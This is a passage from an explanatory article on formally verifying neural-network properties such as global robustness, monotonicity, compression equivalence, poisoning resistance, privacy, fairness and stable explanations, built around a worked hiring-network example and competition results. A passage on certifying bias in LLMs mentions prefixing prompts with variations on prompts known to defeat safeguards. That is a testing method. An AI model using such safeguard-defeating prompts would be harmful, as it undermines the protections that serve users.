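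The hiring network's outputs differ by at most 0.76 for two applicants of the same sex whose scores differ by at most one point and whose experience differs by at most one year. For example, a woman with a score of 2 and five years of experience gets 0.40, and a woman with a score of 3 and four years gets 1.16. If the network accepts one of two such applicants and rejects the other, at least one of their outputs must be within 0.38 of the threshold. A modified network that returned "not robust here" for every output that close to the threshold would satisfy the second version, but it would leave 11 of the 60 applicants without a decision.

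The computational difficulty is bounding two runs together. If a verifier bounds two women's outputs separately over the whole domain, each lies between −0.20 and 2.64, so it can only show that the gap is at most 2.84. Tracking the differences between the two runs from layer to layer gives a much tighter bound. The two values of h1 differ by at most 3.2 and those of h2 by at most 0.6, which limits the gap to 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.6 = 1.24. Boetius and Leue cite a specialised method, the interleaving twin encoding, that links two copies of a network in a similar way.

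The networks that Athavale and colleagues tested had at most 50 neurons. Covering a whole domain is sometimes possible, though. One competition set requires safety properties to hold for every state of a control system, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 queries, but those systems have only two to six input variables.

### Monotonicity

A network is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the output. With x_i for the feature and u for all the others:

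if x_i ≤ x_i′, then f(x_i, u) ≤ f(x_i′, u)

The hiring network isn't monotonic in experience, but it is in the interview score. Each extra point adds 0.4 to the output through h1, and another 0.2 through h2 when that neuron is active.

The words "with everything else unchanged" are essential. Boetius and Leue's printed definition orders the chosen feature in the two inputs but lets all the other features differ. The hiring network would then violate the definition, because a man with a score of 2 and five years of experience gets an output of −0.20, which is lower than the 0.12 for a woman with a score of 1 and three years. Only a network that ignores every other feature could pass. Having net_In give both inputs the same values for the other features fixes the definition.

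Verifiers have proved monotonicity for fairly large networks in special applications. In the competition's set of queries about databases and video streaming, some require a larger output for a larger input, and others limit prediction errors. The networks have from 33,000 to 37 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 queries, although Ladner and colleagues don't break the total down by property. Another set, which seven tools settled completely, includes monotonicity near given data points for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components.

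On the collision-avoidance networks, by contrast, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity queries. So verifiers can handle such queries, but finding one pair of inputs that violates monotonicity is usually easier than proving that none exists.

Designers can also guarantee monotonicity without a verifier. If no weight on any path from income to the credit score is negative, a higher income can't lower the credit score. This restriction is stricter than necessary. It would rule out the hiring network, where the path from the input score through h2 to the output has two negative weights that together have a positive effect.

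### Equivalence after compression

Companies often store a network's weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. Two networks f and f′ are equivalent up to ε on a region R if:

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε, for every x in R

A stricter requirement is that the original and compressed networks always make the same decision. Suppose we round the hiring network's weights to the nearest quarter. Among the 60 applicants, the largest change in output is about 0.70, for a man with a score of 5 whom both versions accept. Only two decisions change, as the rounded network also accepts the man with a score of 1 and no experience and the man with a score of 2 and four years of experience. This raises the number of men accepted from 22 to 24 out of 30, so the network now satisfies the 80% rule that it previously broke. A fairness certificate for the original network therefore may not hold for the compressed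 one.

The 2026 competition had a set of 50 queries about collision-avoidance networks. The set was named "isomorphic", the new query format's term for networks with the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the queries and found counterexamples to the other four.

Tumlin and colleagues' tool, NNV3, can prove that a prediction stays the same under any weight change up to a given size. They tested it on a digit classifier with 2,304 hidden neurons, allowing every weight in one layer to change by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, which is about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. NNV3 certified the predictions for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The experiments changed only one layer at a time, whereas compression normally rounds the weights in every layer. Allowing changes in several layers, or in a wide one, makes the calculation much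 slower. NNV3 also doesn't yet model the whole-number arithmetic that many compressed networks use.

### Poisoned data and privacy

An attacker who can add false records to the training data may be able to change a later decision. Let T(D) be the network that results from training on data D. Its decision about x resists k poisoned records if:

T(D′)(x) = T(D)(x), for every D′ that differs from D by adding or removing at most k records

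A verifier that examines only the finished network can't prove this, because the statement is about all the networks that training could have produced. One solution (Levine and Feizi, 2020) is to split the data into separate parts, train a network on each and take a majority vote. Adding or removing a record affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 70 of 100 networks vote to accept an applicant, 19 such changes still leave a majority of 51 to 49. The guarantee holds for networks of any size, but each network learns from only a hundredth of the data.

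Another method, from Sosnin and colleagues (2024), propagates bounds through training itself. For each weight, it keeps an interval containing every value that poisoned data could give that weight. Uncertainty in one step carries over to the next, so the intervals can become too wide to prove anything.

Privacy is also a property of training. Differential privacy requires that one person's record make little difference to the probability of any result. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible networks:

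P(T(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(T(D′) is in S)

With ε = 0.1, including someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training, and the proof follows from the amount of noise. Nobody has to analyse the finished network, so the proof can cover very large models. Google's VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model released in 2025, has a guarantee of this type, with a tiny additional allowance for failure.

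If a model was trained without such noise, an auditor can use optimisation to try to reconstruct its training records, an approach that Vidal and Ferry survey. This can prove that the model leaks information, but not that it is private.

### Can we trust the confidence score?

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(the prediction is correct | the confidence is p) = p, for every p

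A bank's network is calibrated if about 90% of the borrowers for whom it predicts repayment with 90% confidence do repay. No analysis of the weights can prove this, because it depends on what the borrowers do. The bank can estimate calibration from past loans, but the estimate may no longer hold if its customers change.

Verifiers can prove that confident decisions are stable. Athavale and colleagues combine their verifier with binary search to find the lowest confidence above which a network is globally robust or fair. This doesn't show that confident decisions are correct, since a network could be consistently and confidently wrong about a whole group.

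### Stable explanations and lasting advice

Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations can be unstable. If E(x) is the explanation of the decision about x, stability requires:

E(x) = E(x′), for every x′ close to x that gets the same decision

Formal explanations can fail this test even when they are correct. Suppose the deletion algorithm tries to free experience first, then sex, then score. It explains the acceptance of a woman with three years of experience by {sex, experience} if her score is 1, and by {score, sex} if her score is 2. Both explanations are correct, but a one-point difference in score replaces experience with score in the explanation.

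Proving stability is harder than computing an explanation, because it means comparing the results of an algorithm that already calls a verifier many times. The new query format also can't express the whole problem in one query. A query in this format checks whether some input meets certain conditions, but a claim about minimal explanations also involves "for all" statements inside those conditions.

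Advice on how to get a different decision raises a more practical problem, because the lender may retrain the network before the applicant reapplies. If x* is the applicant's improved record, we want:

M′(x*) = accept, for every network M′ whose weights are close enough to those of M

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues studied this condition in 2023, using networks whose weights are intervals. The hiring network rejects a man with a score of 2 and four years of experience. With a score of 3, he would be accepted with an output of 0.56. If every weight could change by up to 5%, the lowest possible output would be about 0.10, so a retrained network within that range would still accept him. He would also be accepted with one year less of experience, but the output would then be only 0.12, and a 2% change in the weights could push it below 0.

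The calculation works well for two hidden neurons, but interval bounds get looser in larger networks. Retraining can also change the weights by far more than 5% while leaving most decisions the same. In that case, the guarantee may not apply even though the advice would still work.

### Concepts that need a second network

Some requirements concern things that nobody can define in terms of pixels. Xie and colleagues consider a car that has to slow down whenever a stop sign appears. They train a second network g to recognise stop signs and use it in the requirement:

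if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network and the approach neuro-symbolic verification, because it combines neural networks with logical rules. A verifier can treat f and g as one larger network that receives a single image. The team built a prototype on Marabou and tested it on networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits.

The accuracy of g limits what the proof guarantees. If g fails to detect a faded stop sign, the condition is false for that image, and f may accelerate without violating the requirement. If f and g learned the same mistake from the same data, verification won't reveal it. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply reference networks.

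Specification networks could also improve fairness proofs. A query could require equal decisions only for pairs of people that a second network classifies as realistic, which would stop the verifier from returning counterexamples with people who couldn't exist. But if that network had been trained on few members of a minority, it might wrongly classify them as unrealistic, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

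The competition already includes similar queries under other names. In one set, a generative network produces distorted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks whether a classifier still recognises them. The combined networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters, and six tools settled all 72 queries. In another set, a generator produces an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries, with networks of up to 68 million parameters. Only five numbers vary in each query, which makes networks of this size easier to verify.

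### Fairness in images, graphs and language

Most fairness proofs concern tables with at most a few dozen features. For images, Peychev and colleagues' certificates depend on a generative model, just as the stop-sign proof depends on g.

In a social or payment network, a decision about one person may depend on the people connected to them. Changing only the applicant's protected attribute would then be an incomplete test, because the connections can act as a proxy for it. Tumlin and colleagues can bound the outputs of graph neural networks when the features of nodes and connections vary, but their graph experiments are on power systems. The same calculations could be used to check fairness if someone first decided which connections may change along with a person's attributes.

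Text adds another difficulty, because small numerical changes to a sentence's representation don't correspond to small changes in meaning. In the competition's 1,080 sentence queries, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30 numbers. The verifier checks a much smaller classifier of about 4,000 parameters on a box that contains several versions of the sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 queries and found counterexamples to the other 662. A fairness query could use a box containing the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence. But a proof would cover only the classifier, and a counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any sentence.

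For full-size language models, researchers have turned to statistical certificates. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. They put the same randomly chosen text before each prompt, such as random words or a variation on a prompt known to defeat safeguards. An automatic detector then judges whether the model's answers show bias. They repeat this with new random text to compute an interval that contains, with 95% confidence for example, the true probability of an unbiased result.

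If 50 independent trials all came out unbiased, the interval for the probability of an unbiased answer would run from about 93% to 100%, so the model could still give biased answers in up to 7% of cases. Showing that this probability is at least 99.9% would take nearly 3,700 trials without a single biased result.

This is weaker than a proof about the network in several ways:

- It limits how often bias occurs but doesn't rule it out for any particular prompt.
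- It applies only to the chosen questions and the chosen distribution of added text, which may differ from what users write.
- It depends on the bias detector, which can make mistakes.
- There is a small chance that the sample was misleading and the interval is wrong.

The method needs only the model's answers, so it works for models of any size, including those whose weights are secret. NNV3 similarly gives up exact calculation for large image networks, using sampling and a probabilistic guarantee instead.

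### Why have researchers neglected these properties?

Some properties have hardly been verified because they lack an agreed definition. Global robustness has several competing definitions, and fair treatment of connected people has none yet. Monotonicity, equivalence and strict fairness can each be defined in one line, but they have hardly been verified either. The competition has no benchmark set for strict fairness.

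Comparing two runs does take extra computation, but that can't be the whole reason either. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 100 of the monotonicity and comparison queries about collision-avoidance networks, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each. These networks are small, with 300 ReLUs each, and global properties remain difficult to verify when there are many inputs. But researchers could have held such a contest on small networks years earlier.

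For these simpler properties, the benchmarks and the query format seem to have mattered most. The two sets exist only in the new format, which became available in 2026. Only four of the 13 tools have results for the comparison set, and five for the monotonicity set. A set enters the main track only if at least half the participants vote for it, and neither set entered. Participants have little reason to vote for queries that their tools can't read, and without those votes the queries don't count towards the main result, so developers have little reason to support them. This is now easier to change because every set in the main track has a version in the new format.

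A better format won't help with calibration, poisoning or privacy, because those guarantees also need information about borrowers' behaviour or how training works, which isn't in the finished network.
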